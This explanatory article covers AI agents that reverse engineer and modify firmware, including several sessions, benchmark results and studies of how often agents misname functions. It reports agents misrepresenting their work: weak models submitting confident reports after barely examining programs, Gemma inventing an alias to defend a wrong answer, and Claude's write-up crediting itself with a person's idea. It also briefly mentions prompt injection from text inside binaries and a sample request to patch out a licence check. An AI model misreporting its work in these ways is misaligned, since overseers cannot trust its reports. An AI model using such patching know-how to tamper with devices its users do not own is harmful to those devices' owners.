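# AI agents that reverse engineer and modify firmware: security risks and safeguards

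## What does an AI agent do when it reverse engineers firmware?

Firmware is the software that runs a device's hardware, such as the code in a router, a network drive or a brake controller. Manufacturers usually distribute it as one file, the firmware image, which the device writes to its memory when it updates. Reverse engineering means working out what software does without the source code its programmers wrote. Security researchers do it to look for flaws, analysts to study malware, and engineers to make one product work with another. The work is slow and takes training, but language models can now do part of it using the same tools as specialists. A model that works this way is called an agent. It calls a tool, reads the result, chooses the next call and repeats. Some tools also let the agent change the program it is reading.

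### What a firmware image contains

A firmware image for a device that runs Linux typically holds an operating system kernel and a file system with programs, web pages and settings. It may also hold a bootloader, the small program that runs first and starts everything else, though many devices keep the same bootloader across updates. The image also includes checksums, which are numbers computed from its contents that the device recomputes to detect a damaged copy.

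Binwalk, a program that scans a file for known byte patterns, shows how a firmware image is laid out. In a sample listing from datanoisetv, a header for the U-Boot bootloader starts at byte 0, compressed data at byte 64, a file system in the compressed, read-only Squashfs format at byte 1,572,864, and a certificate with a public key at byte 2,621,440. The 64-byte header gives the size of the data behind it, its load address, and separate checksums for the data and the header, so anyone who changes a byte of the data has to recompute both checksums. The Squashfs region is exactly one mebibyte long, so a larger rebuilt file system would overlap the certificate.

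Many firmware images are harder to separate into parts. When a scan finds nothing, according to m2ayill's *Firmware Security Testing Methodology*, the image may be bare-metal code (one program that runs directly on the processor, with no operating system), a small real-time operating system with a custom file system, or encrypted. Analysts then measure entropy, which is how random the bytes look. Low entropy makes encryption unlikely, but high entropy doesn't confirm it, because compressed data also looks random.

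### What compilation discards

A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. It discards the source code's names, comments and most of its structure, as Botmonster Tech's *Ghidra is the NSA tool that reads compiled software* (2026) explains. The resulting file, called a binary, can still contain a table of function names for debugging tools. Manufacturers often remove that table too, and the result is called a stripped binary.

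A disassembler recovers a program's instructions and prints each one as a line of text. This translation is close to mechanical, but it doesn't explain what the instructions are for. The website of REA (Reverse Engineer Anything), an open-source project that connects agents to reverse engineering tools, gives an example from Windows Calculator. One line reads `CMP EAX, 0x5c`, which compares a stored value with the hexadecimal number 5c, and the next line jumps elsewhere if the two match. To learn that 5c stands for multiplication, the reader has to look up Calculator's command numbers. Further down, the code calls several other functions, which the listing identifies only by address.

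A decompiler goes further and reconstructs approximate C-like code, with conditions, loops and variables. Since the original names are gone, it assigns placeholders, such as `FUN_0000f43c` for the function at address f43c. The best-known free decompiler is part of Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released in 2019. Its main commercial rival is Hex-Rays' IDA Pro. The IDA Pro plan that includes every decompiler costs $8,599 a year, according to Botmonster Tech. The survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) found that agents that study a program without running it work from decompiled code, most often from Ghidra or IDA Pro.

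Decompiled code only approximates the original source, and a model adds its own interpretation when it rewrites that code. huli's *Using AI to Do Simple Reverse Engineering* describes a small trial on a stripped Go web server with two planted security flaws, where the agent's output could be compared with the original source. The agent turned the decompiled code back into readable Go and got most of the structure right. However, it changed the address `/me/messages` to `/my-messages` and rewrote the registration function in a safe form, so the reconstruction no longer showed one of the flaws that was still in the real program. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, found both flaws from the same prompt but still got the addresses wrong.

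### One session from image to patch

Agents use these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside software. *Ghidra MCP vs REA* (Aleinikov, 2026) divides the setup into an engine, a bridge and an agent. Ghidra is the engine. The bridge is an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of named operations such as "decompile this function", passes each call to Ghidra and returns the result as text.

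clearbluejar's *pyghidra-mcp Meets Ghidra GUI* records a whole analysis of this kind, on firmware for the D-Link DNS-320L, a network drive that its maker no longer supports. The agent was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), running on a laptop.

The first step is to unpack the firmware image. To do this by hand, a person uses Binwalk's output to find where the file system starts, copies everything from that point into a new file and extracts it. A guide on Mintlify does this for another D-Link product, whose Squashfs region starts at hexadecimal 1A0094. An agent can unpack the image through REA, which runs Binwalk or Unblob, a similar extractor, and passes the programs it finds to Ghidra, IDA or another engine. Unpacking may produce hundreds of files, so the system in *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) assigns agents to single files and instructs them to base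 every conclusion on tool output and stay out of other directories.

In clearbluejar's session, six binaries from the drive were already in the Ghidra project. Gemma listed them, opened one called `nas_sharing.cgi`, and requested decompiled code three times and raw bytes three times. It concluded that `FUN_0000f43c` decodes text from a web request and runs it as a command, which would let a stranger control the drive over the network. This conclusion was correct, but clearbluejar already knew about the flaw and had pointed the model to the function.

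When asked, Gemma then renamed the function `auth_system_exec_rce`, and the new name appeared everywhere the program calls it. Gemma added a comment describing the inputs and the flaw, then read a helper function and renamed it `base64_decode_wrapper`. These edits all went into Ghidra's analysis database, the project file that stores names, types, comments and a working copy of the program's bytes.

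The program filters the incoming text before running it, and clearbluejar then asked whether the call was still vulnerable. The filter's code is in a separate library. Gemma wrongly picked `libsafe_system.so`, apparently because of its name. When it listed that library's functions and didn't find the filter, it made up an alias to explain the gap and kept its answer. The filter was in `libsmbif.so`, which nobody had loaded into the project. Once clearbluejar added it, Gemma read the right code and correctly reported that the filter lets several dangerous characters through.

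An agent sees only the part of the firmware that its bridge returns. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports that GhidraMCP, an early and popular bridge, sometimes failed to supply what the model needed, so the researchers added tools to read raw bytes, text strings and the layout of memory. In *Reverse engineering River Raid with Claude, Ghidra, and MCP*, Strzaliński (2025) worked on an 8-kilobyte Atari game that, like bare-metal firmware, had no information about where in memory it belongs. Ghidra placed it at address 0, so every reference inside the code pointed at nothing. Claude worked out that the program should start at hexadecimal A000, but the bridge had no operation for moving it, so Strzaliński did that by hand.

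The Atari session also reached the last stage, the patch. Strzaliński wanted unlimited lives, so Claude searched for code that loads a number, subtracts one and stores it again, and found where the game takes a life away. The fix was a byte patch, a direct change to the compiled program without its source. It replaced hexadecimal 88, the instruction that subtracts one, with EA, which does nothing. When Strzaliński crashed the plane into a bridge in an emulator, the life counter stayed at three. Claude had misidentified the game as Centipede, which suggests that a model can be right about one routine while being wrong about the program around it.

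To patch a router's firmware, the agent also has to put the changed program back into the file system, put the file system back into the image, and make the checksums match again. Even then, the device may reject the image if it checks for a valid signature.

### The three places an agent can write

Gemma's new names and Strzaliński's new byte are both changes, but they ended up in different places, and the consequences of a mistake depend largely on where the change is.

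A wrong name in the analysis database doesn't change the firmware, but it can mislead whoever reads the project next, including the agent, which sees its own names each time it decompiles the code again. Even a byte patch is harmless while it exists only in the database's working copy. Edits are easy to undo, and in clearbluejar's setup every write by the agent was labeled in Ghidra's undo list. But someone has to notice the error first, and a plausible wrong name gives little reason to look. Errors can also spread between versions of a program. ecosyste.ms' *Ghidra MCP Server* describes a server, ghidra-mcp, that automatically copies documentation from one version to another wherever two functions match. Undoing a name in one project would not remove the copies.

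A change to the program file affects everyone who runs the patched binary or rebuilt image. The program may crash at once, or it may work in every respect but one. Strzaliński's command overwrote a single byte inside the existing file, which is easy to reverse if the original byte is known, but a rebuilt image can't be restored without a backup. Geudens (2026) is more careful with another old game in *Reverse-engineer your first video game with local AI*, where the agent writes a patcher for a reversible change and the reader plays both copies to compare them.

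Once installed on a device, altered firmware controls real hardware. A router that no longer starts cannot download a fix, and its owner may have to open the case and rewrite the memory chip with special equipment. If the firmware runs a motor or a heater, restoring the old version does not undo what the motor or heater did while the altered version was running. Neither session above reached this stage. Gemma's edits stayed inside a Ghidra project, and the altered game ran only in an emulator.

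Bridges differ in how much of this process they support. The official *MCP Server* for Binary Ninja, another commercial disassembler, mostly offers inspection, plus opening and saving files. The server for angr, an open-source analysis framework, can also rename functions and set types and comments. MCPyGhidra, on the Python package index PyPI, includes a tool for patching instructions, and the sample requests in Conare's *Ghidra Headless MCP Server* include one to patch a function so that it skips a licence check. A coding agent with access to a command line is not limited to its bridge's tools. Strzaliński's bridge could not write to the game file, so an ordinary command-line program did it, and such an agent could have run that program itself.

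### How common these tools are

REA's GitHub page showed 445,800 stars on 24 November 2026. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) had put the figure at over 200,000 in October. Star History's *LaurieWired/GhidraMCP* listed 8,300 stars for GhidraMCP in April. A star is a bookmark that takes one click, so these numbers measure interest better than use. Socket's *rea-agents*, an undated package listing, showed REA at version 3.1.0 with 419 downloads a week. Firmware is one of about forty kinds of target that REA covers, along with phone apps, websites and games, and the star count doesn't show how many people use it on firmware.

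The tool makers' behaviour is firmer evidence that the practice is established. Hex-Rays now publishes a free, open-source MCP server for IDA Pro, and the page for mrexodia's earlier community version, *IDA Pro MCP*, tells users to switch to it. Binary Ninja's higher-priced editions have a built-in server. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, maintains *OGhidra 3*, an agent for Ghidra that can run entirely on local models. The ghidra-mcp server has grown to 245 tools, and a rival on GitHub has a group of tools specifically for embedded devices.

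Wider use brings several risks. Wrong names can mislead later work, and edits can be faulty or unapproved. The model can treat text inside a binary as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. REA analyses files locally, but the results go to whichever company runs the model, so proprietary code can be disclosed. The same tools may also make it easier for outsiders to tamper with firmware they don't own.

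## How well do agents understand compiled programs?

An agent that misreads a function may give it the wrong name or patch the wrong byte. In the D-Link session, Gemma was right about one function but wrong about the library it relied on. Researchers measure how often models read compiled code correctly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The best models now solve most of the tasks in the hardest benchmark, but many others still fail on small programs.

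### Programs that no model has seen

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a set of 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch and keep private, so the code can't have been in any model's training data. The programs average about 17,000 lines, at least 30 times the size of those in earlier benchmarks of this kind. The researchers compiled them with different settings and added protections against analysis to about half of the results, which gave 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks that software can grade. For a file compressor, for example, the agent has to write a decoder that restores six archives exactly.

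According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries when it had one try at each and 99.2% when it had four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached 55.9% with one try and 68.7% with four. An attempt counts only if it completes all six tasks. Spence and colleagues report 82.1% and 98.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

All of these runs had no spending limit and none of the companies' cybersecurity safeguards, conditions that ordinary customers don't get. OpenAI also lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5%, but that number matches a different experiment, which kept safeguards on and limited each run to 500 steps and six hours. Under those conditions, Astra fully solved 149 of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It often refused the work as a cybersecurity risk, so it solved 57% of all 262 binaries. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 80 of 254 gradable binaries,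 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 60 of 223.

The 99.2% figure also depends on someone recognising the correct attempt. On 69 binaries, some of Astra's four attempts succeeded and others failed, and the benchmark's private grader identified which were which. About one in eight of Astra's attempts fell short on at least one task, and an analyst with an unfamiliar device would have to work out which ones without such a grader.

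Most firmware is stripped, meaning that the original names have been removed. Removing names from unprotected binaries lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%. Astra's score did not drop, which suggests that it doesn't need the names to understand the code.

### Comparison with human analysts

To compare agents with people, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program, RPC, uses a custom network protocol and generates a password from the clock. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with a flaw that exposes files outside its folder. Each model used IDA Pro through an MCP server with 61 tools and analysed each program five times. Like the human participants, the models could read the code but not run it.

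Every run ended in a written report, which GPT-5.1 graded out of seven points, one for each thing a full explanation should cover. Three people checked 200 of its verdicts on the models' reports, and 94.5% matched their consensus.

For comparison, the researchers picked the ten people with the most points per minute on each program, then compared only their points with the model's. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out a gap of a given size. An ordinary test might find no difference simply because the samples are small, which wouldn't show that the groups perform equally well. The non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the model's average score is at least one point below the human average, and the model passes only if the data contradict that assumption. The researchers chose one point because even strong analysts sometimes missed an item.

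| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open-weight) | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.4 |
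| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs. They averaged about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. But the result covers only two small programs, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it.

The failures are as relevant to safety as the successes. Seventeen runs scored zero. In about 70% of those, the agent made at most two useful tool calls but still submitted a complete report, with claims it had almost no evidence for. A reader who saw only the report could not tell that the agent had barely looked at the program. All of these agents ran on open-weight models.

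Some of the weaker models' trouble came from operating the tools. When the researchers put the whole decompiled program in the prompt, so the model didn't have to fetch anything, Gemma's score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 with IDA's output and to 7.0 with Ghidra's. Gemma is the model clearbluejar ran on a laptop, so a small local model may understand a program better than its score indicates when it has to find the code itself. This approach works only when the program fits in the prompt.

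### How agents read a program

Human analysts mostly followed the call graph, the map of which functions call which others, and kept returning to functions they had already seen. The three successful models jumped between functions that had no direct call between them and seldom went back, a pattern Doria and colleagues call greedy fetching. On RPC, jumps made up 82% of a typical agent's moves, compared with 7% of a typical person's. Repeat visits made up 8% of the agent's function views and 86% of the person's. Both groups saw about the same share of the program.

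People also renamed functions and added comments as they worked, but the best-performing agents never did, although they had the tools for it. They apparently relied on their context window, the text a model can consider at one time. This may explain why they rarely returned to a function, since its code was still in the window. When given the original source code instead of decompiled code, the agents read less of each program and understood it equally well. Greedy fetching therefore seems to result more from unclear code and easy tool calls than from a fixed habit.

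It also depends on the code fitting in the window. The researchers measured the complete decompiled code of 4,000 programs from Windows and Linux computers in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For models with a window of at least a million tokens, 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications filled or exceeded the window. Disassembly needed about twice as much space. For models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the share of Windows applications reached 66.6%.

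The sample contained no firmware. The programs in a Linux-based router are probably closest to the Linux system programs in the sample, so most should fit one at a time. But a firmware image can hold hundreds of programs, and an agent then has to choose which to read.

### Where agents get stuck

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found more failures when testing nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse engineering challenges from capture-the-flag contests, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string, the flag. Of the challenges, 27 came from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. Each model had one attempt per challenge and a $3 budget. With the standard prompt, the models solved between 44.7% and 62.4% of the challenges.

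The researchers also recorded how far each run got through eight stages: identifying the file, mapping its structure, following the control flow, recognising the main algorithm, naming it, working out what a valid input must satisfy, building a solver and producing the flag. On NYU-CTF, agents followed the control flow in 54% of both successful and failed runs. They recognised the algorithm in 76% of successful runs but only 46% of failed ones, and worked out the conditions on a valid input in 49% and 19% respectively. In failed runs, agents could usually open the program and see its outline, but often didn't understand what the central code was doing.

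Half of the failed runs had used up their budget, so Benkraouda and colleagues raised it from $3 to $5. With the larger budget, 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs and 10% of GPT-5's succeeded. When prompted to keep going, the Codex model succeeded in 10% to 15% of the runs in which it had given up. The researchers conclude that the models lacked competence more than resources.

A two-dollar increase is too small to support that conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of $42.50 per binary on SRE-Bench, and its single-attempt success rate without a spending limit rose from 5.8% at medium reasoning effort to 55.8% at maximum effort. More computation can evidently help some models a lot, at least when the increase is large.

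An agent can produce the correct flag without understanding the program. Given only a challenge's description, with no binary and no tools, Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges. It must have memorized these flags from its training data. None of the three models tested this way reproduced an exact NYU-CTF flag. Agents also took shortcuts on picoCTF, where only 6% of successful runs included mapping the program's structure.

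In another check, the researchers renamed challenges that a model had already solved and had it try them again. On NYU-CTF, success fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, which could mean that the models had been relying on familiar names. But each original success came from a single attempt, and the models would probably have failed some of these challenges on a second try even with the old names, so the size of the drop is an uncertain measure of how much they relied on memory.

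### Why the results differ

The two studies have no models in common. The newest in Reveree are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while the human comparison used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Models with similar version numbers can perform very differently. With safeguards and limits in place, GPT-5.5 fully solved 3.8% of its SRE-Bench binaries, and GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82.3% of those it didn't refuse. Reveree's solve rates are therefore a poor guide to the best current models, though its account of where agents fail may still apply when a program is hard enough.

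Program size also matters. Spence and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.5 the same task on different compressors, each compiled in eight ways. It solved all eight versions of a program of about 1,100 lines, in seven minutes on average, and all eight versions of a public compressor with about 200 altered lines. On the full-size private compressor, it solved three of eight and needed more than an hour and a half on average. A model can therefore match strong analysts on a program that is small or resembles public code, but still fail on a larger, unfamiliar one.

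The difference in scoring widens the gap further. In the human comparison, a report earned a point for each thing it explained correctly, even if the agent never finished the challenge. Reveree's solve rate gives no credit for an analysis that stops one step before the flag. For example, its Codex model completed the largest share of the eight stages on average but had the lowest solve rate of the nine models.

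The result on program size is probably the most useful of these for deciding whether to trust an agent with firmware, because the model and the task stayed the same. An agent's good performance on a small utility is weak evidence that it will do well on a large proprietary program.

### Tests on firmware

Only six of SRE-Bench's 262 binaries are firmware. They come from three programs, written in C, C++ and Rust for the same fictional security chip and each compiled at two optimisation levels. The firmware runs without an operating system and has an encrypted start-up process. The agent sends commands to an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, and has to gain full control of the device in six steps. Without safeguards, Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded on every attempt. With safeguards, none of Astra's firmware runs produced a gradable result.

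Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, warns that the firmware scores are noisy because there are so few binaries. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol averages 6 out of 6 in the paper but 5 on the leaderboard because of a single ungraded run, which the paper leaves out and the leaderboard counts as zero.

Some evidence also comes from real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by reverse engineering one of its system components. An app with permission only to read text messages could use the flaw to change or delete them.

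Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude* describes work on one commercial image in more detail. The security company used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, so the result is a minimum for what current models can do. Claude received an encrypted firmware image for SonicWall's NSv, a firewall that runs as a virtual machine, and a decrypted file system from a different version. Its task was to decrypt the image using Binary Ninja, without being told how the format worked or where the key was.

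Claude found an encrypted password in the image and decompiled the firewall's management program to see what it did with the password. The program passed it to HashiCorp Vault, encryption-key storage software that SonicWall had included in the file system. Claude then found three of Vault's unlocking keys in a readable start-up file and correctly combined them into the master key.

Claude repeatedly failed to decrypt Vault's stored data with code it had written, until the Bishop Fox team suggested running the copy of Vault that came with the firewall. Claude did so, replaced an expired access token and extracted the private key it needed. It then failed to decrypt the password because it had assumed the wrong hash function, one of the settings of the encryption method. After a person asked whether it had tried others, Claude used the right one and decrypted the whole image.

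A senior researcher at Bishop Fox had already broken the format by hand, so the team knew that a solution existed and could recognise a dead end. Bishop Fox concludes that Claude had a senior researcher's technical knowledge but didn't reliably notice when it was stuck. Claude's write-up also wrongly presents running Vault as Claude's idea. This is another reason for supervision, since an agent's summary can misstate how a finding came about even when it is right about the firmware.

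These tests leave out much of what makes firmware difficult. The SRE-Bench firmware programs have about 8,900 to 11,000 lines of source code, while Spence and colleagues note that large real systems can have hundreds of thousands or millions. Benkraouda and colleagues also say that contest challenges lack the scale of real firmware. In a large firmware image, the agent also has to find out which programs matter and how they work together. The SonicWall experiment tested this only as far as was needed to find one key.

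Agents are also largely untested on unusual processors. SRE-Bench's fictional chip has its own memory layout and attached components, but its programs were written in ordinary languages, so the chip presumably uses instructions that standard compilers and analysis tools support. Many embedded devices use less common processors, and a decompiler may produce poor output for them or none. An agent would then have to work from disassembly, which takes up more of its context window than decompiled code would.

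The largest gap in this evidence is how well agents understand hardware behaviour. Firmware often works by writing a number to a fixed address, and the effect depends on what is connected there. An analyst may not be able to tell from the code alone whether the number starts a motor, resets a timer or erases a memory chip. SRE-Bench supplied a working emulator, which analysts of real devices often don't have. The agents in the human comparison couldn't run anything, and SonicWall's virtual firewall has no special hardware for an agent to interpret.

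## How often are function names wrong, and what does a wrong name do?

After reading a function, an agent can record what it thinks the function does by giving it a name. A correct name saves others from having to work out the function again, but a wrong one may lead people and other models to misread all the code that calls it. In tests so far, models often chose wrong names, and their scores on firmware were especially low. But those tests used older or smaller models, so the error rate of today's best agents is unknown.

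### What people and agents use names for

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from encryption software. In the source code, `AES_cbc_encrypt` checks a setting and then calls either `CRYPTO_cbc128_encrypt` or `CRYPTO_cbc128_decrypt`. In the stripped version, the decompiler shows a function called `sub_0BA040`, which checks a number and calls either `sub_1B6E10` or `sub_1B6F50`. The logic is still there, but nothing in those few lines shows that the program encrypts data.

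Restoring the name of one called function would make the caller's purpose obvious, but a wrong name can hide it just as easily. If an agent renamed `sub_1B6E10` to `compress_block`, the caller would look like a compression routine even though its code had not changed.

Names also influence which functions analysts and agents read. A large program can have thousands of functions, so they look through the list of names and open the ones that seem relevant. In the D-Link session, Gemma picked the wrong library, apparently because of its name. If an agent gives a dangerous function a harmless-sounding name such as `write_log`, the next reader may never open it.

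### How researchers score a name

Most tests compare the model's name with the one the original programmer chose. Token F1 does this word by word. It splits each name into lowercase word parts, called tokens, and ignores their order. Precision is the share of the predicted tokens that also occur in the original name, and recall is the share of the original tokens that occur in the prediction. Token F1 combines the two:

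F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the original name is `verify_checksum` and a model suggests `verify_signature`. Each name has two tokens and they share one, so precision, recall and the score are all 0.5. That is well above the average in published tests, but the name is badly wrong. A checksum protects only against accidental damage, because anyone can compute one. Making a valid signature takes a secret key, so a signature check can block firmware from anyone without the key. A reader who trusts the suggested name will wrongly believe that the device has this protection.

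Koller and Schmidt (2026), in *Reforge*, describe the opposite case, in which a model suggested "matrix multiplication" for a function named "mat multiply". The two names mean the same thing but share no tokens, so the score is 0.

Counting only exact matches as correct is even stricter, and people would also do badly by that measure. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites an experiment in which two developers independently chose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time.

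### Error rates on ordinary programs

Koller and Schmidt wrote 15 small C programs, compiled them for ordinary PC processors and removed the names. They then gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, one decompiled function at a time, with information about its calls, control flow and variables. Each model had to suggest three names in order of preference.

The models' first choices had an average token F1 of about 0.18 to 0.29. More than half of them shared no token with the original name, so the median was zero. Between 1.9% and 7.1% matched exactly, so the best model was about as likely to choose the programmer's name as another developer would be.

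To find out how many of the names that scored zero were still reasonable, the researchers rescored all 4,837 answers with a language model that measures similarity of meaning, and scored random pairs of names as a baseline. Among the answers with a token F1 of zero, 19.3% were closer to the original name than 95% of the random pairs were to each other. Chance alone would produce 5%, so about one in seven of the zero-scoring names was a reasonable description, or roughly 8% of all answers. The other zero-scoring names were, on average, hardly closer to the original than a random name. By this estimate, nearly half of all answers were unrelated to the original name.

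Koller and Schmidt warn that these scores don't generalise, because the programs were few, small and artificial, and the test covered only one compiler, one type of processor and one decompiler. The seven models tended to fail on the same functions, which suggests that the decompiled code often didn't contain enough information to identify those functions. An agent can look for more information about a function by reading the functions that call it or running the program, but the models in this test couldn't.

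At the highest optimisation level, the compiler merged or deleted 40% of the functions, but the rest were about as easy to name as before. This is encouraging for firmware, which manufacturers usually compile with optimisation to save space.

Basque, Doria and colleagues judged names by meaning in *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper from the 2026 NDSS security symposium, and produced a more favourable estimate. They watched 48 people analyse the programs RPC and Secrets. Doria and colleagues later used the same people's results for the human side of their comparison with agents. Each person had a language model's help on one of the two programs, chosen at random, and could ask it to rename a function. The researchers checked the new names by hand. For example, they accepted `handle_connection` for `handle_request`, which has the same token F1 as the checksum mistake above.

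For 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, the models named the function correctly 85% of the time and the people 66%. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. For the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and the people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

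Models from 2024 and early 2025 misnamed about four in ten custom functions, and human analysts misnamed about a third. The models that have since matched the best analysts on these two programs would probably name functions more accurately, but the best-performing agents in that comparison never renamed anything, so it provides no error rate for their names.

### Error rates on firmware

Tests on firmware are fewer and use weaker models. In 2024, *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering* reported that GPT-4 was good at explaining code in general but uneven in detailed technical and security analysis. In 2025, Liu, Di and Jiang built a prototype that uses ChatGPT to name functions in decompiled firmware (*Function Renaming in Reverse Engineering of Embedded Device Firmware with ChatGPT*).

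Won and colleagues took 500 functions from the firmware of ARM microcontrollers, the small processors that control simple devices. They removed the names and decompiled the code with Ghidra and IDA Pro. They tested seven small models, with 13 to 15 billion parameters, that had extra training on decompiled functions from ordinary programs. The table compares the models' scores for function names on firmware with those on ordinary ARM programs, where scores varied with the optimisation level.

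| F1 for function names | Ordinary ARM programs, Ghidra | Firmware, Ghidra | Firmware, IDA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.04–0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| WizardCoder | 0.07–0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 0.08–0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.09–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.11–0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

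With Ghidra's output, every model did worse on firmware than on ordinary programs for the same type of processor, and five of the seven scored less than half as high. The scores are low even though Won and colleagues give credit for synonyms. In their worked example, `get_file_name` scores 0.8 as a guess for `extract_trim_name`, compared with 0.33 under plain token F1.

Their explanation is that function names in firmware are specific to devices. For example, `HAL_delay` is a common function that makes a device wait. ("HAL" stands for hardware abstraction layer, the code between a program and the chip it runs on.) The name did not appear in the models' extra training data, so the models had little chance of producing it.

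Accuracy also depends on the processor and the decompiler. On ordinary programs, every model did worst with MIPS, a type of processor found in many home routers. The best F1 score on MIPS was 0.07, compared with 0.38 on 32-bit PC processors. On firmware, most models named functions slightly better from IDA's output than from Ghidra's, but named variables much worse. Phi-4's score for variables fell from 0.17 with Ghidra to 0.02 with IDA. A model that works well with one decompiler may therefore need to be tested again with another.

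These scores are a poor guide to how a leading agent would perform, because the models tested were far weaker than those at the top of SRE-Bench, accepted only 1,024 tokens of input and were given one function at a time. The results are more relevant to people who run a small model on their own computer, perhaps to keep proprietary firmware out of the cloud.

### How suggested names affect analysts

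Basque and colleagues also measured whether the models improved people's understanding. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 23% used the models to rename functions, and 64% to summarise what a function does. The researchers then built the most common uses into IDA Pro and ran an experiment with 24 novices and 24 experts.

After each program, participants explained in writing how to solve it, and the researchers graded the explanation out of eight. Their comprehension rate was this grade divided by the minutes spent. With a model's help, the novices' rate was about 98% higher and roughly equal to the experts', while the experts' rate barely changed. Because the rate depends on time, part of the novices' gain may have come from finishing sooner.

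The names contributed little to this gain, as far as the researchers could tell. They counted names together with the types and comments that people add to an analysis. Experts ended up with an average of 84 items with a model and 54 without one, and novices with 67 and 41. People who wrote more items themselves tended to understand the program better. The number of items the model wrote had no such relationship with understanding, and the researchers conclude that most of the model's items were unhelpful.

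A missing correlation is not enough to support that conclusion, especially with only 48 people. The link between understanding and handwritten names could also run the other way, since someone who understands a program has more to write down. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces analysts to commit to an explanation of the code, and that they lose this benefit when a model chooses for them.

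False reports of security flaws did more visible harm. Three participants described a nonexistent buffer overflow in RPC, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its memory area. Each had asked a model for vulnerabilities and received this one as a suggestion, and each spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. People who asked the models to find flaws also tended to understand the program less well.

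However, having a model did not make mistakes more common overall. Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, split evenly between people with a model and people without one.

### Wrong names compared with missing names

Functions in a stripped program start with placeholder names, so the useful comparison is between a wrong name and a meaningless one. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. Each function had one version with its original names, one with meaningless names and one with misleading names. The models had to predict what each function would return for a given input. Fifty computer science students had done the same task in an earlier study.

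| Correct predictions | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the names made almost no difference to the accuracy of the two strongest models, but misleading names lowered it by 10 to 12 percentage points. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. Four other models scored below 15% on every version, too low to show much about the effect of names.

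Overall, the students did about equally well with meaningless and misleading names. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, perhaps because they ignored the names and followed the code. There were few of them, so this result may be due to chance.

Using a larger set of functions, Le and colleagues also looked for answers that were both confident and wrong. These made up 10% of answers when the function names were especially misleading and the model was unusually uncertain while writing the answer, and 5% when neither was true. The first group had only 80 answers, so this difference is based on very few errors.

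The study is evidence that a wrong name can be worse for a model than no name. But the models were small, and they read short pieces of source code, not decompiled firmware. The researchers also made the names misleading on purpose, whereas a name that an agent gets wrong by accident usually fits the code at least partly. That could make it less harmful, or just harder to notice. GPT-6 Astra's success on stripped programs shows that it can work without names, but not that it would ignore wrong ones.

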